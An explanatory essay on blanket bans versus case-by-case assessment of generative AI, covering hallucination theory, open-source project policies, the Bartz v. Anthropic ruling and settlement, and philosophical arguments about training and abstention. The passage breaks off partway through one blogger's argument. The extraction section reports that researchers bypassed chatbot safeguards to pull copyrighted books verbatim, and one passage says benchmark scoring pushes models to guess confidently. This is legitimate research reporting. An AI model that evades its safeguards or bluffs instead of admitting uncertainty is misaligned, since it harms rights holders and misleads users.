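# Refusing to Use AI Tools on Ethical or Legal Grounds: Blanket Bans and Context-Specific Assessment

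## The question, the grounds for refusal and the forms it takes

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or sound from patterns learned from very large collections of existing work. Large language models (LLMs), the kind that produces text and code, power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some people and organisations refuse to use generative AI tools because of how companies made them or what the tools produce. A refusal can be a blanket ban, which forbids a tool or its output regardless of the task, the user or how the output is checked. The main alternative is context-specific assessment, in which people decide for each kind of use whether the benefits outweigh the harms that remain after safeguards, and usually hold the user responsible for the result.

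A volunteer who edits a free online reference work might have to decide whether to use an AI tool that would condense her sources into a draft and save her an hour. She knows that its developer trained it on books copied without permission and that it sometimes invents facts. Checking every sentence against the sources would catch most of the inventions but use up part of the hour saved, and it would not address the copying of the books. If she checks badly, another volunteer will have to fix the mistake later, or a reader will believe it.

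### How a language model is trained and why it errs

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a program predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, compares the prediction with what follows, and adjusts a very large set of internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Copied books matter to this stage because it needs so much text. The resulting model estimates which strings of words are likely. Likely strings are usually grammatical and often true, but a false sentence that closely resembles true ones can also get a high probability. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model further, partly by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer.

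Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that errors follow from pretraining even when every sentence in the training text is true. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood that a model produces.) Their argument turns the model into a sorter of statements. Half the test items are valid statements and half are falsehoods drawn at random from a set E of plausible ones; the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of falsehoods in the set. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

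error rate ≥ 2 × (share of items sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a calibration term that is small after pretraining. Birthdays show what this means. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern in the text helps with a birthday that the text never mentions. The model sorts such statements little better than chance, and most of the dates it generates will be wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts false answers on at least a fifth of them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Kalai's own birthday, and asked for a reply only if the date was known, three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong.

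A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, so post-training could in principle remove many of them. Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because of how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes the errors to raters, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

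### Three kinds of ground

*The case against generative AI* (Minimum Viable Blog, 2026) lists more than fifty reasons for refusal, grouped by whether the reader cares about truth, the economy, or consent and human rights. Sorting the reasons by where the fault lies is more helpful for choosing between a ban and case-by-case assessment.

A defect of origin is a wrong done in making or supplying the tool. The best-known example is training on pirated books, which American courts have begun to rule on. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht (2025) lists others that critics raise: data centres consume electricity and water, and workers in Kenya and Nigeria have handled traumatic material to refine the models, some for as little as $1.50 an hour.

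A defect of output is a fault in what the tool produces, such as a false statement, a citation to a nonexistent source, or bad code. The *AI policy* (2024) of Gentoo, a Linux-based operating system developed by volunteers, objects to content that looks plausible but is meaningless.

The remaining ground is the burden AI use places on other people, including reviewers, learners and communities. Gentoo's council complains of the "unfair human effort" that reviewers must spend finding mistakes made by a contributor's AI tool. According to one proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), a ballot on AI held by another volunteer operating-system project, newcomers who depend on an LLM never learn the work and so cannot replace the experienced people who burn out.

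How often people act on each ground is hard to say. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) tallies the ethical reasons that scientists who program gave for not adopting the tools. The environment came up 25 times, the practices of AI companies 24 times, general mistrust 13 times, degraded code and professional duty five times each, and lost skill twice. The tally covers only ethical reasons, so it probably misses many people who avoid the tools because the results are poor. The general public gives different reasons. In a poll of 2,055 British adults for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% said they deliberately limit their use, most often because they are concerned about data privacy, security and compliance (29%) or prefer their present way of working (22%). Privacy is hard to place in the sorting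 above, because it is a burden on other people only when the user types in something that concerns someone else.

### Grounds that fade and grounds that last

Some of these grounds, most clearly defects in output, disappear when the tool improves, so a rule based on them should have an expiry date or at least a review. Hallucinations "have become less common", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an expert report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that the model had the lowest hallucination rate on one benchmark of factual questions among models that answered at least 45% of them correctly. Good test scores do not show that a tool is good enough for work, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six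 models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. A model could still have a very low error rate on the questions people actually ask, and an editor needs only a tool whose errors, after checking, are no worse than her own.

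Defects of origin are different, because a better model does not undo the copying of the books used to train it. But authors may be paid, or another company may train a model on licensed work. De Fine Licht similarly argues that wrongs involving labour and the environment come from the practices of particular companies and are not inherent in the technology. This kind of ground for refusal therefore lasts for a given model but may not apply to its competitors. Energy is an intermediate case, since the electricity for training has already been used, while each further use draws more, and engineers can reduce that amount.

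Better AI tools may also reduce some burdens on other people and increase others. Reviewers should have less to correct as errors become rarer, although a rare error in fluent prose may be harder to spot. Learners may be worse off, because the better the tool does the work, the less reason a beginner has to learn to do it. Gentoo's ban combines copyright, ethical and quality concerns in one rule. Its council may revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool that raises none of these concerns, so better code alone would not lift it.

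### The forms refusal takes

*Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies* (Sano-Franchini, Fernandes and McIntyre, 2024), a guide by three writing scholars, defines refusal broadly as the range of ways in which people or groups deliberately choose not to use generative AI, where they are able to. People may not be able to refuse if their employer requires the tool. The simplest form of refusal is personal abstention, which needs nobody else's agreement except perhaps a manager's. *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) describes two American workers whose employers excused them from using AI on grounds of religious or humanist belief. Because the employers consented, neither case sets a legal precedent.

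A boycott of one company targets a supplier rather than the technology. The QuitGPT campaign of 2026 objected to the political ties of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It asked people to drop ChatGPT and, as Geo News (2026) reported, switch to other AI platforms. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, gives the campaign's own count of more than 1.5 million people who had taken action, which includes people who only shared boycott messages.

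Organisations can refuse AI in other ways. A rule on the output forbids submitting AI-written work but lets contributors use AI for research or criticism. One of the proposals on Debian's ballot took this form. A rule on the tool forbids using AI at any stage of the work. Gentoo's ban covers anything "created with the assistance of" such tools, which on a plain reading would cover a fix that a contributor wrote by hand after asking a chatbot to explain an error message. The mildest measure is to ask people to avoid AI and prefer human work where practical, with no penalty for those who don't.

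The form of a refusal should match the reason for it. A rule about AI output makes sense for someone worried about invented facts or reviewers' time. It makes very little sense for someone who objects to models being trained on pirated books, because a contributor who uses AI only for research still benefits from those books. Boycotting a company addresses a complaint about that company's conduct, but it doesn't help a learner who would rely just as heavily on a rival's product.

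### The argument for refusal and its opponents

Most refusals rest, openly or not, on an argument of this shape:

1. The tool has a serious defect, in its origin, in its output or in the burden it puts on other people.
2. Using the tool causes, supports or profits from that defect.
3. No benefit or safeguard cancels this.
4. So people should not use the tool.

Opponents who deny that there is a serious defect mostly dispute the facts, arguing that training on copyrighted work is lawful or that the harm is small. De Fine Licht equates the electricity used to train GPT-4 with a year's use by 2,000 American households, and compares that with the country's roughly 145 million housing units. *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026), an essay on the duty not to use generative models, is sympathetic to the view that something is wrong but finds the details of each of the usual arguments more complicated than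 refusers allow.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the word "AI" covers no single class of things, so a criticism of one system may not hold for another, and a ban on "AI" may forbid tools that lack the defect. This argument does not necessarily support the use of chatbots. The linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney, who reject "responsible use" as an untenable middle ground, also want to distinguish between the technologies called "AI". In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026), they give the example of software that reads printed text from images, which a researcher can value without having to defend chatbots.

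Other opponents accept the defect but deny that using the tools connects a person to it. De Fine Licht argues that companies train general-purpose models for the whole market, so one university's refusal would hardly change how much they train. Critics of this reasoning can cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined many torturers each adding an imperceptible amount to a victim's pain. Each does wrong, though none makes a noticeable difference. De Fine Licht answers that a single university's effect on the climate is practically zero, but this does not really answer Parfit's example, since each torturer could say the same about the victim's pain. The stronger reply is that a student's use may add nothing to the energy spent on training. Even then, the refuser can appeal to complicity, the idea that taking part in or supporting a wrong is blameworthy whether or not it makes a difference,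 though philosophers disagree about how far that idea extends. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, grants that AI risks terrible harm but argues that boycotts will not make it go away. That is an objection to abstaining as a strategy, but a much weaker one to abstaining in order not to profit from a wrong.

Defenders of context-specific assessment usually dispute the claim that no benefit or safeguard is enough, and can grant the rest of the argument. Checking is a safeguard against defects in the output, and the statement that won Debian's vote relies on it by making contributors answerable for whatever they submit. Bender and Muldowney ask how people who claim to verify every output without losing their own skills could know that they are safe. That is a good question for a user who lacks the expertise to see an error, but it has less force in the editor's case, where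 the sources are at hand and a second volunteer can compare them with the draft. Checking does nothing about a defect in a tool's origins, so there defenders have to point to compensation for the people wronged or to a benefit large enough to outweigh the wrong.

The fact that AI is widespread is not in itself such a benefit. In *AI is here to stay*, an article on universities, the philosopher Mitchell-Yellin (2024) compares AI with meat. People will go on eating meat, but Mitchell-Yellin argues that it would still be odd to discuss only how to eat it responsibly and never whether to eat it at all. Mitchell-Yellin accepts that the benefits of some uses of AI may outweigh the harms, and does not call for universities to ban it.

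### From a reason to a decisive reason

If the tool has a serious defect and using it does support the wrong, the editor has a reason not to use it, but other reasons may outweigh that one. Philosophers call such a reason *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts to some extent. De Fine Licht presents an argument for restricting student use that concludes only that there is a strong *pro tanto* reason to do so, and then describes how a university with such a reason could still face a dilemma, because a ban might disadvantage its students, especially the most vulnerable.

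De Fine Licht also objects on grounds of consistency. Computers contain materials whose extraction damages the environment and exploits workers, so a university that treated every such link as decisive would have to give up its computers too. Bender and Muldowney dismiss such comparisons as "whataboutism", a charge of hypocrisy that would block action on any front. The objection does defeat the view that a tainted origin always settles the matter. It does not defeat the more modest view that the harms count against both computers and chatbots, but that computers are worth it because a university cannot function without them, whereas universities managed without chatbots until a few years ago. The dispute then depends on how much good the tool does in the work at hand.

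A rule needs even more support than a personal decision because it binds people who do not share the reason behind it. It also has to be better than alternatives such as buying licensed tools with privacy protections or joining other institutions to press companies for better labour practices. De Fine Licht cites evidence that bans lead people to use AI secretly, which would leave students without guidance and reviewers without warning. The volunteer editor may therefore have enough reason to avoid the tool even if the project she works for does not have enough reason to ban it for everyone.

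## Pirated books and the Anthropic settlement

Of the wrongs in how AI tools were made, training on pirated books has the fullest public record, because three American authors sued over it in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and the judge described in detail what the company had done. The case ended in the largest copyright settlement in American history. People who refuse to use AI because "the companies stole the books" often cite it as if it were conclusive. There is strong evidence that one part of Anthropic's conduct broke the law. Whether training on authors' work wronged them is a philosophical dispute, and even a user who believes it did could owe them nothing.

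### How Anthropic got its books

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, in 2021. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 early that year, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew had been copied without permission. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. The downloads included many duplicates, such as five copies of one novel by Andrea Bartz, the lead plaintiff. Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books but preferred to steal them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog".

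The company later grew uneasy about training on pirated books, for legal reasons, and in 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Another large technology company soon reached a licensing deal with a publisher. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

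Anthropic put pirated and purchased files into one permanent library, and its engineers chose subsets to train different models. It kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again. Anthropic valued books for their good writing, and Alsup noted that it could have trained its models without books if it had hired staff writers and paid for more computing.

### The 2025 ruling

American fair use law permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Anthropic asked Alsup to rule before trial that all its copying qualified. He assessed the copying separately by purpose and reached different results. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* summarizes his analysis of each factor.

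Alsup held that training was fair use, comparing a language model to a person who reads the classics, memorises them and then writes something new. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books almost word for word, but still ruled for Anthropic on training because the authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave a user an infringing copy. The authors also argued that AI would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. He accepted that a market in training licences might develop but held that the law does not entitle authors to exploit it.

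Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for. Keeping the pirated library was not fair use, because all four factors weighed against it and buying a copy later did not undo the earlier theft. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Alsup doubted that any company could justify pirating books it could have bought, even if it trained on them immediately and then deleted them. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" but did not have to decide the point, because Anthropic had kept its copies.

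Under this ruling, Anthropic broke the law in the way it acquired the books. A developer that buys and scans a used paperback would owe the author nothing more for training on it. The Copyright Alliance represents rights holders. Its *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* welcomes the ruling's treatment of piracy and argues that Alsup gave too little attention to market harm.

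### The settlement and what became of the models

The ruling left the damages for piracy to a trial. American law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so the 482,460 works eventually covered by the settlement could in theory have cost Anthropic about $72 billion. In August 2025 the two sides agreed on $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before costs and fees, four times the ordinary statutory minimum. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By then claimants had come forward for more than 91% of the works, and the owners of only 1,802 had opted out. She rejected the lawyers' request for $187.5 million in fees as a windfall, and unspent fees stay in the fund for the authors.

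Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the approval. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement site, both sides treat the deal as in force unless a court lets a late appeal go ahead, and the administrator expected to send the first payments by 15 November 2026. Anthropic is paying in instalments, which Courthouse News lists as $300 million after preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval, and $450 million on each of the next two anniversaries of the preliminary approval.

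The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the LibGen and PiLiMi files and any copies made from them, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence. It does not require any change to Anthropic's models. One objector asked for the models to be deleted, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that the request went beyond the settlement. She also relied on Anthropic's statement that no model it has sold was trained on any part of either dataset.

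That statement seems to conflict with Alsup's finding that Anthropic trained various models on portions of Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. Both can be true if the models trained on LibGen and PiLiMi were never sold. The statement is the company's own account and does not mention Books3. Alsup had complained in 2025 that Anthropic resisted disclosing on the record which copies it used, and that it took back a spreadsheet showing the mix of copies. Someone who refuses Claude because it learned from pirated books may therefore be right about Books3 but wrong about LibGen. The books Anthropic bought and scanned are enough to support an objection to training on books without their authors' permission.

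The settlement also covers far fewer books than Anthropic took. To qualify, a book needed a standard commercial book number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. It also had to come from LibGen or PiLiMi, which excluded books found only in Books3. Several Italian publishers asked the court to widen the list and lost, though owners of unlisted books can still sue. The Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observes that the most substantial objections came from people the settlement left out. Those included gave up claims about past copying and training, but kept claims about Claude's output and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. New suits continue, and the complaint in *Kwon v. Anthropic* (2026), filed in May, again alleges that the company took works from pirate libraries to train Claude.

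### Rulings that went another way

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors, because they had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. He disagreed with the comparison to schoolchildren, since a model lets one person produce an enormous number of competing works with little effort. A separate claim, that Meta passed pirated books on to others while downloading them, went forward.

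Earlier in 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas had rejected a fair use defense in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had copied summaries from a legal database to build a rival search tool. Alsup treated that case as different because Ross's tool found existing court opinions and generated no new text. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia heard Ross's appeal in December 2025.

European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model is itself a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music-rights society, against OpenAI. It held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics, that this was unlawful reproduction, and that the European exception for text and data mining did not excuse it. It also held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for lyrics produced by simple prompts. The decision was open to appeal. In the same month the English High Court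 rejected the main copyright claim in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain, and the judge held that an image model that stores no pictures is not an "infringing copy". Getty got permission to appeal on that point.

None of these rulings came from a country's highest court, and the Anthropic settlement ended its case without setting a precedent, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Whether all AI training is illegal is therefore still an open question, so a ban based on that claim lacks settled legal support, but a ruling does support refusing to use tools from a company that kept a pirated library.

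### When a user is liable

A person who types a question into a chatbot does not copy the books that trained it, so authors ordinarily have no claim against her for the training. Someone who downloads a model to run on her own computer may be in a different position, because if the model contains copies, as the Munich judges held, downloading it could be copying too. This is one reason the disputed point in *Getty* matters to users as well as developers.

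Most of a user's risk comes from what she publishes. American copyright infringement does not require intent, so someone who publishes a passage substantially similar to a protected one can infringe even if she has never seen the original and believes the tool composed it. Her ignorance may only lower the damages, to as little as $200 a work. Anyone may use facts, ideas and general style. A claimant must also show that the text came from the original and not from coincidence, and would probably cite the model's training data. Courts have had few chances to decide how widely that argument applies.

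In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave models short extracts from books and calculated how likely each model was to continue them word for word. Most models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, had memorised nearly all of a few famous ones, including the first *Harry Potter* novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

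Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested commercial chatbots in *Extracting books from production language models*, supplying the opening of a book and repeatedly asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced about three-quarters of the first *Harry Potter* book without any attempt by the researchers to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly the whole book after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. This weakens the assurance Alsup relied on, that filters keep such text from users. But the researchers were deliberately extracting a very widely copied novel, so the results are weak evidence of how likely this is in everyday use. The risk is probably highest for text that appears many times on the web, such as song lyrics, well-known poems and the openings of famous books.

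Vendors have promised to take on some of this risk by indemnifying customers, which means defending a customer whom a rights holder sues and paying the resulting bill. Microsoft made this promise to business customers in September 2023, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic followed within months. The terms differ, but they commonly exclude free and personal accounts, customers who switch off the filters, prompts meant to reproduce a protected work, and output that the customer has altered. An indemnity does not make an infringing publication lawful, and a court can still order the customer to take the text down.

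Suppose the volunteer editor, using a free account, asks a chatbot for a paragraph on a shipwreck. The answer includes 150 words that appear almost exactly in a historian's recent book of 100,000 words. She checks the facts, which are correct, and publishes the paragraph. Copyright doesn't cover the facts of the wreck, but it does protect the historian's sentences, which the editor has now reproduced and distributed.

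She could plead fair use. The work is factual, she took 0.15% of it, nobody will skip the book because of one paragraph, and her project is free and educational. But the paragraph serves the same purpose as the original, without comment or credit. She might well win, but she would be defending herself at her own expense, because a free account comes with no indemnity. The historian would probably ask her to remove the passage, and the dispute would end if she did so promptly. If she refused, she could no longer plead ignorance, and the possible damages would rise.

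A company with a business account would probably be covered in the same position, unless an employee had reworded a few of the sentences and the contract excluded altered output. The historian could also bring a claim against the vendor. If the vendor were Anthropic, the historian could do so even after receiving a share of the settlement, because the settlement did not release claims about output.

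Checking the paragraph against other accounts of the wreck would not have caught the copying, since every fact was right. Searching for a few distinctive phrases would have caught it only if the book's text were online. The safer method is to give the tool her own sources and compare its wording with theirs, which she has to do anyway to find invented facts. Little of this supports a ban, because copied passages are a defect in the output and the same remedies work for them as for other such defects.

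### Did training wrong the authors?

The law might permit something that still wrongs people. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, a paper by a philosopher of engineering ethics about image generators, starts from what protesting artists say and asks which kind of theft they could mean. It cannot be a heist, since the artists still have their pictures. Copying does happen, because generators sometimes reproduce a training image, but too rarely to be the main complaint. Imitating a living artist's style harms the artist, yet human beginners imitate too. Goetze settles on the theft of labour, and builds the case on John Locke's theory of property:

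1. People own themselves, and therefore their labour.
2. By mixing their labour with materials that they are free to use, they come to own the result. Artists mix theirs with ideas, language and technique that belong to everyone.
3. Developers took the resulting works without permission to build their models.
4. Someone who bakes a cake from stolen grain has no right to the cake, however much work went into the baking.

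Goetze argues that AI art is theft even though human artists also learn from one another without asking, because the two cases differ in consent and scale. On Goetze's account, artists who show their work expect others to draw inspiration from it, much as people who post family news expect friends to read it. They did not expect mass collection for training, so developers needed their explicit consent. A human artist also borrows slowly from a few sources, while a generator draws on billions of images and produces pictures fast enough to crowd out competing artists. Following John Rawls's theory of justice, Goetze objects that the gains go to rich companies and the losses to people who were already disadvantaged. Goetze extends the charge of theft to ChatGPT and any other system built on work taken without consent.

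*Don't train your model on my novel* found that a sizeable minority of recent novels carry a statement on the copyright page forbidding AI training. These statements probably have no legal force, but they are some evidence against the idea that authors accept training as just another kind of reading.

Critics of the theft argument accept that artists stand to lose income but deny that anyone has stolen from them. They point out that copyright forbids copying but has never given owners control over every use of a work. A right to veto any useful application would resemble a patent, and would also restrict human artists who learn from their predecessors. The critics add that hand-weavers lost income to power looms in the same way, and nobody calls that theft. On this view, the right response to artists' losses is something like public funding for the arts.

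This is a strong reply to the labels "theft" and "copyright infringement", but a weaker one to Goetze's appeal to consent, because an act can break a reasonable expectation without being theft. It also depends on the premise that a trained model contains no copies, which the extraction experiments have since shown to be false for some works in some models. Goetze's points about scale and unequal gains still hold, but as complaints about fairness, and they would apply equally to a generator trained entirely on pictures whose owners had consented.

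In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, a 2026 commentary in *Philosophy & Technology*, Bozenhard looks for a reason to restrict machine training that would not also restrict human learning. The commentary responds to James McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), which argues that a site owner may welcome readers but block programs that collect training data, just as a gallery may welcome visitors but forbid photography. Bozenhard objects that this right belongs to the site owner, while most artists depend on large platforms, some of which train their own models on what users post.

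Bozenhard proposes that the difference lies in responsibility. People, unlike AI models, can be blamed for plagiarism, praised for an inventive reworking, and asked to justify how they use others' work, and creative life depends on this accountability. The proposal explains why a model is not simply another apprentice, but it is less clear that it shows the authors have been wronged, because the engineers who picked Anthropic's books for their good writing can answer for that choice. Bozenhard replies to a similar point that responsibility may then be spread too widely among developers, and leaves open what property right would follow.

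### What a person who benefits owes

If Goetze is right that developers wronged the authors, the editor still took no part in it. Paying a developer might make her complicit, which is a separate ground for refusal, but some philosophers hold that merely gaining from a wrong can create duties to its victims. Suppose a man illegally diverts a stream, ruining one neighbour's crop and doubling another's. The lucky neighbour had no part in this, yet many people feel she should not keep the whole gain while the other goes hungry.

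Daniel Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), explains this as a matter of consistency. He argues that someone who sincerely condemns a wrong should not be content to keep what she gained from it while the victims go without redress. Robert Goodin, in *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing* (2013), argues for giving up such gains. Carl Knight, in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (2013), doubts the principle because the usual examples support an equally simple view, that lucky people should help unlucky ones whether or not anyone did wrong. If Knight is right, a comfortable user of a chatbot trained only on licensed books has as much reason to help struggling writers as a comfortable user of one trained on pirated books.

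Even if the principle is sound, it applies only if the user's gain comes from the wrong. If the wrong is piracy, the editor may have gained nothing from it, since Anthropic could have bought the books, and later did buy millions, so the saving went to the company. If the wrong is training without consent, much of the tool's fluency may come from it, and she does benefit.

Refusing the tool is also an odd way to meet the duty that comes with benefiting from a wrong. Christian Barry and David Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016), tie that duty to cases where keeping a benefit prolongs the victim's loss, as when someone rides a stolen bicycle and so keeps it from its owner. An editor who closes her account returns nothing to any novelist. A magazine that generates its illustrations instead of commissioning them is in a different position, because each picture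 replaces work that the wronged artists would have sold. The case for refusal is strong there, and the magazine could act on it by hiring an illustrator.

Compensation fits the editor's case better than refusal. If ten million users shared a debt the size of the Anthropic settlement, each would owe a modest $150. No scheme collects such payments, but she could buy books or give to a fund for writers. Someone who never chose the benefit, such as a reader shown an AI summary above her search results, plausibly has no duty to refuse or to pay.

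### Whether a settlement or a licence removes the objection

Compensation from the company should reduce whatever its users owe. The Anthropic settlement does this only for the piracy of the listed works. It pays nothing for training on purchased books, which Alsup had held to be lawful, and nothing to authors outside the list. Filing a claim also does not amount to consent. An author who wanted the models deleted could not get that from the settlement, and one who opted out would have had to sue alone. The high rate of claims shows that owners preferred $3,000 to a lawsuit, which is some evidence that they found the sum acceptable for what had already happened.

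Licensed training data meets the objection about consent if the person who made the work agrees. A publisher or platform that holds the rights can sell them against the maker's wishes, which is Bozenhard's worry about McIntyre's gallery. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer with a lawfully bought copy does not need a licence. The article *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes to change this by giving copyright holders a new right over the use of their work in AI training. Such a right would let authors enforce the expectation that Goetze describes.

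Goetze argues that even if developers paid royalties, the speed and scale of generation would still take opportunities from artists and pass the gains to large companies. This objection applies when the tool replaces someone who would have been paid, wherever the training data came from, so switching to a licensed model does not answer it. An unpaid volunteer who uses the tool to condense her own sources is usually not replacing anyone who would have been paid.

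## Two computer scientists on refusing to use AI themselves

Some people would refuse to use a company's chatbot even if the company had paid every author whose books it trained on, because they object to how it uses its money and influence. In March 2026 two computer scientists discussed that objection in linked blog posts. William J. Bowman, who teaches at the University of British Columbia, concludes in *Against Vibes Part 2* that using a generative model is wrong only when the particular use causes harm. Jonathan Chan, in *Why I don't use generative AI*, accepts Bowman's main point about the industry's power but refuses to use the tools at all.

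### Bowman's rules about harm

Bowman complains that people argue about the ethics of AI without stating what they think makes an act wrong, and so begins with some assumptions:

1. Enjoyment is good and harm is bad.
2. People have a duty not to cause harm. They have no duty to cause enjoyment.
3. Nobody can measure goods and harms, and a harm always outweighs a pleasure.
4. If every available choice causes harm, including doing nothing, none of them is unethical.
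5. People are responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee.

With the third assumption, Bowman rejects utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall. Bowman thinks that theory exists to justify harm. Most people who judge AI use case by case weigh harms against benefits, but Bowman holds that an avoidable harm makes the use wrong however large the benefit. If the volunteer editor can foresee that her AI draft will mislead a reader, the hour she saves does not justify using it.

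Taken literally, this forbids a great deal. Someone who drives to a friend's party adds a little to air pollution for pleasure, and almost nobody thinks that is wrong. Bowman can avoid condemning the drive only by treating the pollution as too uncertain or remote to count. The fourth assumption creates a different problem, because it leaves some choices unresolved. A clinic without a radiologist may harm some patients if it lets an AI tool read their scans and others if it leaves the scans unread, and Bowman's theory does not determine which it should do. Bowman accepts such gaps, preferring to admit ignorance.

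### The arguments Bowman rejects

Bowman first considers the argument that generative models use too much electricity, and replies that electricity does no harm in itself. The emissions from generating it are harmful, but they depend on the source, and renewable sources are growing. Bowman adds that one person's use does not affect whether a company builds another data centre.

On copyright, Bowman doubts that publishers have lost money and denies that breaking copyright law is in itself unethical. Copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, and Bowman believes this monopoly does significant harm of its own. Bowman does not address the charge that developers took people's labour without their consent.

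Bowman treats complaints about poor AI work as complaints about the people who use AI. Someone who submits a thoughtless AI-written paper is to blame for wasting the reviewers' time, just as someone who blocks a neighbour's sinks and leaves the taps running is to blame for the flood. But Bowman grants that poor output can justify keeping models out of settings where nobody can assure the quality. As for jobs, one person's use of AI probably puts nobody out of work, and Bowman suspects that many companies blame AI for layoffs they wanted anyway.

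Bowman objects to the arguments about electricity and poor work partly because they would no longer apply if the models improved. That shows only that the duty to refuse would not be permanent. Drivers must obey a weight limit on a weak bridge today even though engineers may strengthen the bridge next year.

### The argument from power

Bowman accepts one argument in part. The essay uses "AI" as the brand name of an industry that sells generative models. The industry lets owners of capital replace skilled workers, and because useful models cost billions of dollars to run, anyone who wants one has to go to the companies that own them. Bowman finds that the rejected arguments make more sense when seen this way. Companies build data centres where water is already scarce because they have the power to take it from people who need it. They also push unreliable output into web search, customer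 service and decisions about whom to arrest.

An argument for abstaining would then run as follows:

1. The AI industry uses its power to do harm.
2. It is wrong to add to that power.
3. Using a generative model adds to it.
4. So it is wrong to use a generative model.

Bowman accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. Investors and lenders support the industry, and most subscriptions appear to lose money. Bowman suggests that the companies would keep all their power even if everyone on earth boycotted them. In Bowman's view, uncritical use, uncritical reporting and helping to deploy the industry's products widely do strengthen it.

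Bowman doesn't think people have a duty to abstain from AI, but does see a duty to deny the industry power. Bowman tries to meet that duty by teaching people how the models work and pressing the university for restrictions. Members of Bowman's lab may use generative models if they can explain and defend every line of the result. Bowman has spent only $10 on AI, for experiments, but sometimes uses the free professional accounts available to faculty and has no qualms about models that run on a local computer.

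### Why Chan refuses anyway

Chan disputes the third step. Software companies have put language models into search engines, code editors and websites for downloading documents. Chan guesses that they judge the success of these additions by tracking use, much as advertisers pay for space because they can count clicks. Each use would then be evidence to a company that people want its product, and would encourage other organisations to buy it.

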